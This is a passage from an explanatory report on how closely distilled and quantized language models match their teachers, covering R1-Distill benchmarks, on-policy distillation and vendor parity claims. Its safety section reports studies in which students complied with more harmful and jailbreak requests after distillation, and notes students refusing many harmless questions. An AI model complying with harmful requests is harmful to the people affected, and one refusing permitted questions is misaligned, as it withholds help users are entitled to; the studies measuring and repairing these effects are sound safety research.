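The raters probably responded to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untrained LLaMA also used one 13% of the time. The student with the most training data did so 81% of the time, nearly as often as a second reply from ChatGPT (83%). The share of replies in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The researchers had also removed coding prompts because crowd workers could not reliably judge them, so the ratings did not cover coding ability, which is easy to check by running a program.

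Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitating a teacher's abilities broadly would require far more data or a stronger base model. DeepSeek's distilled students, released in January 2025, had both, and their training text included worked reasoning.

### The R1 students beside R1

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models learned from R1's written output, without any reinforcement learning of their own. The table gives their percentage scores from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with recovery relative to R1 in brackets.

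| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 (36) | 83.9 (86) | 33.8 (47) | 16.9 (26) |
| Qwen-7B | 55.5 (70) | 92.8 (95) | 49.1 (69) | 37.6 (57) |
| Llama-8B | 50.4 (63) | 89.1 (92) | 49.0 (69) | 39.6 (60) |
| Qwen-14B | 69.7 (87) | 93.9 (97) | 59.1 (83) | 53.1 (81) |
| Qwen-32B | 72.6 (91) | 94.3 (97) | 62.1 (87) | 57.2 (87) |
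| Llama-70B | 70.0 (88) | 94.5 (97) | 65.2 (91) | 57.5 (87) |

No student matches R1 on any of the four tests. The two largest trail it by 3 to 10 points, and the gap widens quickly below 14 billion weights. The share of R1's score that a student keeps also depends on the test. The 7B student keeps 95% on MATH-500 but 57% on LiveCodeBench, so a developer could truthfully call it nearly equal to R1 or little more than half as good, depending on which test they cite.

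MATH-500 scores make the students look closer to R1 than they are because the problems are easy for all of them. The 32B student's score is 97% of R1's, but it makes about twice as many errors, getting 5.7% of the problems wrong compared with R1's 2.7%. GPQA scores make the smallest student look better than it is because guessing gets 25% on the four-option questions. The 1.5B student's score is 47% of R1's, but it keeps only 19% of R1's lead over guessing.

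DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts per question on AIME and GPQA, so random variation between attempts has little effect on the scores. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the 32B student's lead over the 70B student could easily disappear on another year's exam. The 70B student, a Llama model, needs much less memory than R1, which has 671 billion weights, but it needs more computation per token because it uses all 70 billion of its weights, while R1 uses only 37 billion.

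### How the comparison model changes the verdict

Next to other models, the same 32B student looks better or worse.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Same base, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 |
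| OpenAI GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The student scores lower than its teacher and higher than every other model in the table on all four tests. Both results are useful to someone choosing a model, but only the first is evidence about whether the student matches its teacher. A student can outscore another company's model simply because its teacher was much stronger than that model.

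The third row shows how much of the student's score depends on R1. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-weight Qwen base with large-scale reinforcement learning, without R1's output. That model scores 94% as high as R1 on MATH-500, where the student scores 97% as high, so most of the student's performance there could be achieved without distillation. On AIME, it scores only 59% as high as R1, compared with 91% for the student, which is much stronger evidence that the student learned from R1's solutions.

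Comparisons with other companies' models also depend on the choice of test. DeepSeek's 1.5B student beats GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AIME and MATH-500 but scores lower on GPQA (33.8 against their 49.9 and 65.0) and LiveCodeBench (16.9 against 32.9 and 38.9). DeepSeek calls it remarkable that the student outperforms "the best closed-source models", but neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained in long reasoning. OpenAI's o1, which was, scored 79.2 on AIME.

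### Tasks outside the training data

On one narrow task, a small student can match a much larger teacher. In *DecisionRank* (2026), students with 1.7 and 4 billion weights learned to rank search results by relevance. Before training they scored 39.7 and 46.2 on a standard retrieval test, and afterwards both scored 64.7. Their teacher, the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4, scored 64.4.

Students often do much worse on unfamiliar tasks. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) describes an 8-billion-weight student that learned from 37 of its teacher's worked examples. The teacher solved 20 of 44 new tasks, while the student solved about half as many, 9 on one attempt and 11 on another. The student solved 14 tasks on at least one of its two attempts, or 70% of the teacher's total, but the teacher had only one attempt. *MIND* (2026) reports that ordinary distillation often made 1.5-billion-weight students worse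 even on tasks that differed only slightly from their training data.

A better teacher does not reliably produce a better student. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 and 235 billion weights often produced weaker students than QwQ-32B did, and pairing R1 with a 3-billion-weight student often gave poor results. This suggests that the student's capacity matters more here than in Stanton's experiments, perhaps because a small model may be unable to follow solutions that a much larger one can write.

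Students can also inherit their teachers' weaknesses. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) compared teachers that had specialised in one field to different degrees. The most specialised teacher produced the best student in that field, but the student's other abilities fell sharply, as the teacher's had. A more gently trained teacher produced a student that still gained 13.4 points in the field and kept more of its other abilities.

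Some students do generalize well. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026), students were trained on symbolic reasoning problems stripped of real-world content. On one realistic task, 13 of the 16 students outscored their teacher, and the best scored 81.7 against the teacher's 77.1. But the gains were concentrated on a few tasks.

Distillation during a model's initial training can also help more on unfamiliar text than on familiar text. With one teacher in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), perplexity was 0.3% worse than without a teacher on text like the training data, but 1.6% better on other text. This is evidence that distillation makes better small models, but it doesn't show that they match large ones.

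### Training on the student's own attempts

A student that trains only on its teacher's solutions never practises recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher reads it and assigns probabilities to the next token at every position. If the student has just written "7 × 8 = 54", for example, the teacher may strongly favour a word that begins a correction. Training then reduces

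Σ P_S(x) log(P_S(x) / P_T(x))

at each position, where P_S and P_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token x. This is the KL divergence used earlier with the two models' roles reversed, and it mainly penalises tokens that the student favours and the teacher does not.

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation gave a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 student better results than ordinary distillation or reinforcement learning on three tests outside the training domain. These comparisons don't measure how close the student comes to its teacher.

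In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first used a small controlled experiment to measure how much of a teacher's ability a student keeps. They trained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps. They then trained one copy of it, the teacher, on problems with 11 to 14 steps, and trained another copy, the student, to learn from the teacher on those problems. The student closed 93–96% of the gap between the starting model and the teacher on problems with 11 to 14 steps, but only 76–86% on problems with 15 to 17 steps, which neither had trained on.

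The team next used Qwen3-32B to teach Qwen3-8B, with three sets of mathematics problems as training data. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the students averaged 99.3% of the teacher's score. On three harder competition tests, they averaged 3.0 points below Qwen3-8B before distillation, even though the teacher was generally better than Qwen3-8B. Distillation therefore showed no benefit on the harder tests, although the GSM8K and MATH-500 scores alone would suggest that the students matched their teacher. The three competition tests have only about 100 problems in total, so the small loss may be noise, but a large gain would probably have been visible.

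The losses were larger, at 8.6 points, when the teachers were versions of Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning on the same data. Those teachers had fallen 11.4 points below the original model. However, the researchers classed a test as familiar only if all three of these teachers kept more than 97% of the original's score, so on every unfamiliar test at least one teacher had kept 97% or less. Part of this loss therefore comes from how the researchers grouped the tests. The Qwen3-32B result is less affected because they did not use that teacher's scores to form the groups.

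Abilities that a student learns separately may not combine. Wang and colleagues trained one student with a teacher for code and another for long inputs. The student improved on every test of the separate skills, but its score on coding problems with long inputs stayed near its starting level, below both teachers' scores. Across three such combinations, students scored 18–24% below the best teacher on the combined task.

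Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*. Their student models trained on English mathematics problems improved on Chinese mathematics, chains of linked problems and code. Problems that the teacher never solved were as useful for training as those it always solved, which suggests that the students learned ways of reasoning rather than particular answers.

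This broad transfer occurred mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. One 7-billion-weight student ended up much weaker when trained by a 14-billion-weight teacher from a different base than by a 7-billion-weight teacher from its own base, even though the larger teacher scored higher. Students can also pick up a same-base teacher's weaknesses. One such teacher was worse than its student at science, and training on its feedback lowered the student's GPQA score.

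That difference makes the two studies easier to reconcile. Two models from the same base normally have the same number of weights, so the student needs no less compute to run than its teacher. A smaller student usually needs a different base, as Qwen3-8B does when Qwen3-32B is the teacher, and Li and colleagues found that transfer between different bases is mostly limited to the kind of problem used in training. Their best results therefore show how well distillation can pass new skills between models of equal size, but they are weak evidence that a smaller student can match a larger teacher.

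A large size gap between teacher and student can also make the teacher's feedback less useful. In *SOD* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student trained with standard on-policy distillation did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. When the training gave less weight to unreliable feedback, the student did better with the larger teacher.

Wang and colleagues eliminated the losses on unfamiliar tests by combining a more capable teacher with broader training data. Separately, they added training that preserves the base model's behaviour, which raised scores on five of eight unfamiliar tests but slightly lowered scores on familiar ones. On-policy training thus nearly closes the gap between student and teacher on familiar tasks and can narrow it on unfamiliar ones, but none of these studies shows a much smaller student matching its teacher on all tasks.

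### Facts, long inputs and other languages

There is little evidence on how much factual knowledge students of reasoning models keep. DeepSeek compared the R1 students on mathematics, science and programming, but not on simple recall. R1 itself has a mixed record on facts. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), it made more factual errors than DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same base without R1's reasoning training, on all six tests of long answers. On short factual questions, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 scored higher than V3 in English (30.1% against 24.9%) but lower in Chinese (63.7% against 68.0%). Students trained on R1's text may copy its errors along with its reasoning, but confirming this would require testing the students directly.

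The pruned and distilled Llama models that von Rad and colleagues tested kept knowledge better than reasoning. Unlike the R1 students, these models started with part of their teacher's weights, so their results are weak evidence about what the R1 students keep.

Distillation can greatly improve a student's performance on long inputs without bringing it level with its teacher. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ramos, Alves and Martins, 2026) describes how researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on questions about long documents in more than 30 languages. They first trained it to imitate written answers, then combined rewards for correct answers with feedback from Qwen3-32B on the student's own attempts. The student's average score on RULER, the long-input test described earlier, rose from 64.5 to 74.8. Its score at 128,000 tokens rose from 11.0 to 44.5, while its performance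 on short inputs held steady on average.

Combining rewards with teacher feedback worked better than using either alone, so distillation does not explain all of the improvement. The training produced a much better small model, but Ramos and colleagues compared it with its base and other small models, not with Qwen3-32B, so it is unknown how much of Qwen3-32B's ability it recovered. The student's score at 128,000 tokens is still far below its average across lengths.

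The most encouraging result on languages is the transfer from English to Chinese mathematics in Li's experiments, but it was strongest between models with the same base, and Qwen models already handle Chinese well. As with quantized copies, showing that a distilled student matches its teacher in another language requires a test in that language.

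## Refusal and other safety behaviour after distillation

A distilled student may not learn its teacher's refusals. DeepSeek finished training R1 with reinforcement learning that rewarded both helpful and harmless answers. Its paper on R1 doesn't describe such a stage for the distilled students, and worked solutions to mathematics problems contain no refusals for a student to copy.

Many students start as finished chat models, and distillation can also weaken the refusals they already had. If every new training example is a helpful answer, the model may become more willing to answer any request.

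These two failures need different comparisons, one with the teacher and one with the student before distillation. Suppose the teacher complies with 3% of harmful requests and the student complies with 10% before distillation. If the student complies with 6% afterwards, it is less safe than its teacher but safer than it was. If it complies with 15%, it is less safe than both the teacher and the student before distillation.

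### Students that copy harmless answers

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) measured how far students' safety falls below its starting point after training on harmless data. The students were released chat models with 2 or 3 billion weights, and the teachers were larger models from the same families. The students trained on about 15,000 everyday instructions, learning equally from reference answers and from the teacher's probabilities.

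The researchers trained students with and without the chat template, the set of markers that shows a chat model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. They used the template in their main tests, as most users would. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on SORRY-Bench and on HarmBench, a similar collection. The last column is for students trained on the reference answers alone, without a teacher.

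| Student and test | Before | Distilled, no template | Distilled, template | No teacher, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
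| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

Gemma's compliance rate on SORRY-Bench rose by 35 points with the template and by 3 points without it. The students still refused the most blatant requests, and none of the distilled students complied with more than 6% of AdvBench requests.

Most of this damage seems to come from further training in general rather than from distillation. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose just as much when it was trained without a teacher. The teacher clearly added to the damage only on HarmBench, by 17 points for Llama and 6 for Gemma.

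Budathoki and colleagues name the student's template as the main cause, but its role is also less clear than they suggest. When the student used the template but the teacher received plain text, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose by only 2 points. With no teacher, the student's template raised it by 37 points. Perhaps a teacher that receives plain text limits the rise, but the experiments don't show why it would.

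### Students that copy refusals

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on a safe teacher's refusals can make it less safe. They collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages and trained three chat models on the replies. They then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge.

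The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. Among the students, Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 5.0% before training to 21.6% after it, Qwen3-8B's from 5.7% to 8.3%, and Llama-3-8B's from 12.5% to 13.9%. The rises for Gemma and Qwen recurred when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, while Llama's was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.73). Three larger students also became less safe, by 8.4 points for the one with 13 billion weights, 6.8 for the one with 12 billion and 0.9 for the one with 14 billion.

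Zhang and colleagues offer three explanations:

- **Borderline replies.** Many of o1-mini's replies were careful discussions of a sensitive subject, not plain refusals. A student may learn from them to engage with harmful requests. An AI judge put 33.1% of the replies in this class and 57.2% among simple refusals.
- **Amplified weaknesses.** The student may magnify the teacher's own occasional failures.
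- **Forgetting.** Narrow training may overwrite older abilities, including refusal. Mathematics scores on GSM8K fell by 4.6 to 7.8 points.

The first explanation has the best support, because leaving out the borderline replies lowered the rate of unsafe answers for all three students. The evidence for forgetting is mixed, because Gemma's and Llama's GSM8K scores fell by almost the same amount but only Gemma became much less safe. No experiment isolates the second explanation.

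Some of the rise in Qwen's unsafe replies may reflect better command of some languages, because a model that cannot write an intelligible answer looks safe on such a test. In Swahili, 87% of the original model's replies were invalid (incoherent or irrelevant). After training, invalid replies in Swahili and Javanese became less common and unsafe ones more common. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese together account for about 70% of Qwen's overall rise.

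### Students that learn to reason about safety rules

A more ambitious method, deliberative alignment, teaches the student why a request is unsafe. The teacher reads a prompt with the relevant safety rules, then writes its reasoning and an answer. The student trains on that reasoning and answer but never sees the rules. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) applies this method to six small chat models, using six R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B as teachers.

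For five of the students, the paper gives results on three sets of harmful prompts both before and after training. In 22 of the 35 student-teacher pairs, the student became safer on all three sets. In 5 pairs it became less safe on all three, and the other 8 had mixed results. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies on the largest set, WildJailbreak, for four of the teachers.

| Student | Before | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | QwQ-32B |
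|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.1 | 14.4 | 11.6 | 13.7 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.1 | 26.4 | 26.5 | 18.8 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.8 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 28.6 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.4 | 22.2 | 9.8 | 19.3 | 54.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.7 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 47.3 | 20.4 |

Distillation can therefore add safety behaviour as well as remove it. The gains may be somewhat inflated because Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training answers and judged the test replies.

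A safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. Larger teachers wrote fewer harmful replies to the training prompts, but Llama-3.2-1B's rate of harmful replies was 11.0% with an 8-billion-weight teacher and 47.3% with a 70-billion-weight one. Pathmanathan and Huang emphasise this gap between teacher and student, but its size is uncertain because they compared the teachers on the training prompts, not on the three test sets.

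The choice of teacher affected ability more than safety. Qwen2.5-14B was about equally safe after learning from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (22.2%) and from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (21.0%). But on a selection of MMLU questions, it scored 27.4% with the small teacher, close to what guessing would give, and 75.3% with the large one.

Students also applied the rules inconsistently. When the researchers drew eight replies to each harmful prompt, many prompts whose first reply was unsafe got safe replies more than half the time. Reinforcement learning with a safety reward did not reliably fix this. In 7 of 12 pairings, it raised the rate of unsafe first replies on WildJailbreak, in one case from 11.0% to 34.1%.

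### R1's students beside ordinary chat models

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared four R1-Distill models with instruction-tuned (instruct) models of the same size and family. In the table, toxicity is the average score, from 0 to 100, that an automatic classifier gave to the models' continuations of toxic text. Stereotyping is the percentage of replies that an AI judge found to endorse a stereotype. Each cell gives the instruct model's result, then the R1-Distill model's.

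| Student | Toxicity, neutral instructions | Toxicity, instructions to be offensive | Stereotyping, neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 11.9 → 23.3 | 27.5 → 36.4 | 16 → 39 |
| Qwen-7B | 32.6 → 15.7 | 57.4 → 46.4 | 2 → 2 |
| Qwen-14B | 27.4 → 22.4 | 57.7 → 47.7 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama-8B | 8.1 → 19.7 | 8.1 → 50.1 | 0 → 1 |
| Average | 20.0 → 20.3 | 37.7 → 45.1 | 4.5 → 10.5 |

Kini and colleagues report that average toxicity after distillation stayed close to the instruct baseline, at 20.3 against 17.7. Their baseline includes a fifth instruct model that has no distilled counterpart, and without it the gap nearly disappears. But the averages are close because large differences between individual models offset each other. Two distilled models were more toxic than their instruct counterparts by more than 11 points, and one was less toxic by 17.

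The rise in stereotyping under neutral instructions comes almost entirely from the smallest student. With adversarial instructions that named no particular group, all four students gave more stereotyped replies, though the smallest again had by far the largest increase.

On average, the students disclosed private information less often than the instruct models. The test prompts contained personal details such as email addresses, followed by a question asking for one of them. After three examples of refusing such questions, the instruct models disclosed the detail 22.4% of the time and the students 5.1%. After three examples of answering, the rates were 96.5% and 49.7%. Part of this difference may come from a broader tendency not to answer, since the students also declined 32.0% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the instruct models.

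On HADES, a set of harmful requests, the instruct baseline had a safety score of 80% and the distilled models scored 20%. That is a serious gap for anyone replacing a chat model with an R1 student. The gap does not show that distillation removed refusals, because none of the four students tested started from the instruct model in the comparison. According to Pathmanathan and Huang, the two smaller Qwen students started from mathematics models and the other two from base models. Only the 70B student, which Kini and colleagues did not test, started from an instruct model.

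Near-baseline toxicity is not typical of models that learn from written reasoning. Kini and colleagues also tested three s1.1 models, whose average toxicity was 41.9, compared with 24.0 for instruct models of the same sizes. They class the s1.1 models as supervised fine-tuned rather than distilled, although the R1 students also learned by supervised fine-tuning.

### Repairs and their cost in ability

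Three of the studies tried to prevent or repair the losses. The table compares the student before distillation, after ordinary distillation and with the repair. Each study measured unsafe rates on its own test, so the rates are comparable only within a row. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with reference answers.

| Repair | Student | Unsafe replies (%): before, distilled, repaired | Ability: distilled → repaired |
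|---|---|---|---|
| Train without the chat template | Gemma-2-2B | 16.0, 51.4, 19.2 | ROUGE-L 30.2 → 23.6 |
| Use the template for half the examples | Gemma-2-2B | 16.0, 51.4, 38.9 | ROUGE-L 30.2 → 29.6 |
| Train on simple refusals only | Gemma-2-2B | 5.0, 21.6, 12.0 | GSM8K 53.0 → 55.3 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 12.5, 13.9, 5.9 | GSM8K 62.6 → 61.5 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 5.7, 8.3, 4.0 | GSM8K 87.5 → 87.7 |
| Choose among eight replies | Qwen2.5-14B, taught by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35.4, 9.8, 3.3 | MMLU 57.0 → 42.2 |
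| | Llama-3.2-1B, taught by R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 18.7, 47.3, 44.2 | MMLU 42.3 → 40.2 |

Leaving out the chat template preserves most of Gemma's refusals but loses most of the benefit of distillation, since the original model already scored 22.4 on ROUGE-L. Using the template for half the examples keeps 93% of that benefit but also 65% of the rise in unsafe replies.

The protection is also mostly limited to prompts that use the template. When Budathoki and colleagues tested without it, the Gemma student trained without the template gave unsafe replies to 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 19.9% for the original. Across three students and two tests, five of the six unsafe-reply rates were higher than the original's. The researchers found that training without the template hardly changed how the students represent harmful and harmless requests internally, but they measured this with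 the template on. Training in one format may leave behaviour in the other mostly unchanged.

Training on simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they had been at the start, though still less safe than o1-mini. Gemma regained only part of the safety it had lost. The students' mathematics scores remained 4 to 9 points below their starting level. The method also removed more than 40% of the training examples, so the reduced amount of training may explain some of the safety improvement. The safety test contained only harmful prompts, so it could not show whether the students had begun to refuse harmless ones, although their GSM8K scores show that they did not refuse everything.

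Pathmanathan and Huang reduce a student's unsafe replies without further training by generating eight replies and choosing one. They found that unsafe replies tend to leave the student in an internal state close to that of its starting model, so they choose the reply whose final state is least similar. Averaged over all 42 pairings, this cut unsafe replies by 28% to 35%, depending on the test, but lowered GSM8K scores by 8% and MMLU scores by 11%. Picking the best layer for each model and test gave larger safety gains with no average loss of ability, but that choice relies on the test results, and they present it as an upper bound. Each answer also requires eight replies and a pass through the starting model, which uses up much of the computing that a small student is supposed to save.

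## How developers support parity claims in their releases

Most people who download a quantized or distilled model never compare it with the original and rely instead on the developer's announcement, technical report or model card (the page that describes a released model). Some developers list scores for both models side by side. Others give only an average score, or compare the new model with other companies' models but not with the original.

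Releases from the past thirteen months include both distilled and quantized models. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, on 10 August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta distilled it from the much larger Muse Spark and also offers two quantized builds for home computers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, both with 4-bit weights. The chip maker NVIDIA then converted Kimi K3 to its own NVFP4 format.

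The table summarises the evidence in Meta's technical report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) and download page *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* and *Kimi K3*, and NVIDIA's model card for Kimi-K3-NVFP4 (2026). The last three rows show whether the developer tested the released model on long inputs, other languages and safety.

| | Muse Glimmer, quantized builds | Muse Glimmer, as a student | Kimi K2 Thinking | Kimi K3 | Kimi-K3-NVFP4 |
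|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | "minimum to no degradation on agentic tasks" | "inheriting its reasoning depth and tool-use reliability" | "lossless reductions in inference latency and GPU memory usage" | No parity claim | Scores only |
| Compared with | BF16 version | Two rival models | Rival models | Rival models | Kimi K3 as released |
| Benchmarks | Average of 15, unnamed | 26 | At least 19 | 30 | 6 |
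| Items per benchmark | Not reported | 30 to 2,500 | Not reported | Reported for two | Not reported |
| Runs | Not reported | 3 to 10 for most | 4 to 32 for many | 3 to 5 for some | Not reported |
| Margin or uncertainty | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Long inputs | Not reported | Yes, to 128K tokens | Agent tasks, to 256K | Web search, to 1M | One test |
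| Other languages | Not reported | Yes | Chinese web search | Not reported | Not reported |
| Safety | Not reported | Yes, precision not stated | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

None of the five columns contains an equivalence margin or a confidence interval. Singh likewise found that none of 16 audited parity claims declared a margin in advance. Only NVIDIA lists separate benchmark scores for a copy and its original, as Kurtić and colleagues did for Llama 3.1.

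### A strong case: NVIDIA's copy of Kimi K3

NVIDIA ran both versions of Kimi K3 on the same six benchmarks with the same sampling settings. The table shows each change in score as a number of questions. NVIDIA does not say how many questions each benchmark contains, so those counts come from Meta's report, which covers the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original (%) | Copy (%) | Change (points) | Questions or tasks | Change (questions) |
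|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.2 | 92.8 | −0.4 | 198 | −0.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.4 | 58.6 | +0.2 | 288 | +0.6 |
| τ²-bench telecom (customer service) | 80.6 | 79.8 | −0.8 | 114 | −0.9 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 75.0 | 75.1 | +0.1 | 1,730 | +1.0 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 74.4 | 74.9 | +0.5 | 100 | +0.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 80.3 | 80.2 | −0.1 | 89 | −0.1 |

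Each score changes by about one question or less. The average falls from 77.0% to 76.9%, a recovery of 99.9%. The tests cover very different skills, so a large loss in any one skill would probably be visible.

A single run on 198 questions can score 92.9% (184 right) or 93.4% (185 right), but not 93.2%, so NVIDIA must have averaged several runs. The card does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate the uncertainty. As a rough guide, if NVIDIA had run each test once and 10% of outcomes had flipped, the standard error of the average would be about 1.0 point, and the results would rule out only a true drop of more than about 1.8 points. Averaging more runs would lower that limit.

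NVIDIA had to retest the original itself to make a fair comparison. Moonshot AI reports that the original scores 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 81.6% on MMMU-Pro, but NVIDIA measured 80.3% and 75.0%. Comparing NVIDIA's copy with Moonshot's announcement would show a loss of 8 points on Terminal-Bench, nearly all of it due to differences in testing, such as Moonshot's use of its own agent software.

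The result is weak evidence about NVFP4 copies of 16-bit models. Kimi K3 divides most of its weights among 896 "experts" and uses 16 of them for each token. The original stores the expert weights in MXFP4, which is already a 4-bit format, and the attention weights in BF16. NVIDIA converted the expert weights to NVFP4 and the supported attention weights to FP8. MXFP4 and NVFP4 use the same basic values, and NVFP4 has finer scales, so many expert weights may not have changed. Meta also tried a mix of NVFP4 and MXFP8 on the BF16 version of Muse Glimmer, and recovery was lower, at 98.3%. NVIDIA offers its own NVFP4 copy of Muse Glimmer, but Meta's result does not apply directly to that file, because the two companies may have rounded different parts of the model.

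NVIDIA's tests also don't cover refusals or languages other than English, and only AA-LCR was designed to test long inputs. NVIDIA validated the copy with a limit of 196,608 tokens, less than a fifth of the 1,048,576 that Kimi K3 accepts. The suggested launch command uses an FP8 key-value cache, but NVIDIA does not state on the card whether it used one in the benchmark runs.

### A weak case: the "lossless" Kimi K2 Thinking

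The software developer Simon Willison quotes Moonshot's description of Kimi K2 Thinking as an INT4 model with "lossless" savings in time and memory. Moonshot's announcement reports results only at INT4 and compares them with those of other models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Testing at INT4 helps people choose a model because the scores apply to the file they would download, but it does not show that the rounding was lossless. The evidence supports only the weaker of two possible meanings of "lossless" here.

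Moonshot used quantization-aware training. When such training ends, the developer can save the rounded weights without changing them further. The saved INT4 model should therefore behave like the model at the end of training, apart from small differences in software.

Users are more likely to take "lossless" to mean that the model is as good as it would have been without rounding. Testing that would require a second model trained the same way but without rounding, or at least scores from just before the rounding began, and Moonshot published neither.

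The earlier Kimi K2 Instruct cannot serve as the missing original for K2 Thinking, because K2 Thinking was also trained to reason at length. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, notes that K2 Instruct has the same architecture and number of weights as K2 Thinking but uses FP8. Willison gives their file sizes as 1.03 TB and 594 GB, respectively. If the reasoning training added 12 points to a score and rounding to INT4 removed 3, K2 Thinking would still score 9 points higher, and comparing the two models would not reveal the loss.

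Moonshot AI says it used quantization-aware training for K2 Thinking because reasoning models write long answers, so ordinary quantization often lowers their performance substantially. The studies of 3-bit and 4-bit reasoning models support that concern. The training may well have prevented most of the loss, but comparing K2 Thinking with other companies' models cannot show how much remains.

Moonshot simulated MXFP4 weights and MXFP8 activations for Kimi K3 from the first stage of fine-tuning onward, and does not claim in its announcement that the rounding is lossless. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, also have MXFP4 expert weights, and OpenAI evaluated them at that precision. For such models, a parity claim makes sense only for copies derived from the low-precision original, such as NVIDIA's version of Kimi K3.

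### Muse Glimmer's quantized builds

Meta tested the quantized builds it distributes, but published only their average scores over 15 unnamed benchmarks. The bits per weight in the table are each build's size in bits divided by the 27.84 billion weights in the language part of the model.

| Version | Size (GB) | Bits per weight | Average score (%) | Recovery (%) | Average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
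| BF16 | 55.7 | 16 | 75.7 | 100 | 11,070 |
| Larger build, for 32 GB of memory | 19.65 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 99.9 | 11,417 |
| Smaller build, for 24 GB of memory | 16.8 | 4.8 | 74.8 | 98.8 | 10,774 |

The larger build is closer to 6 bits than to 4, although Meta describes the compression as "approximately 4-bit". Meta divided the build's weights into 418 units and used an automated search to choose a precision for each. The search assigned 6 bits to 237 units, 5 bits to 130 and 4 bits to 51. This build's near-perfect recovery is therefore weak evidence about models that average 4 bits.

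Meta's download page lists a loss of 0.2% for the larger build and 1.0% for the smaller one, while the averages in the technical report imply 0.1% and 1.2%. The page's figures may be in percentage points, or the two sets of figures may come from different runs. The smaller build meets the 99% standard that Helcig and colleagues use if its loss is 1.0%, but not if it is 1.2%.

The averages could also hide a large loss on one test, since an average drop of 0.9 points across 15 benchmarks could be a drop of 13.5 points on one and none on the rest. Meta's claim is about agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools to complete a job, but the average mixes these with reasoning tests. Even a separate agentic score might not show an increase in failed tool calls like the one Jang and colleagues found in Gemma 4.

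Chance may account for some of the difference between the builds. If each benchmark had 300 questions, Meta ran each benchmark once, and 20% of answers flipped, the standard error of the average would be about 0.7 points. The smaller build's true loss could then be anywhere from zero to 2 points, and the larger build could be up to 1.2 points worse than the BF16 version. The real uncertainty may be higher or lower, since Meta doesn't report how many questions or runs this comparison used.

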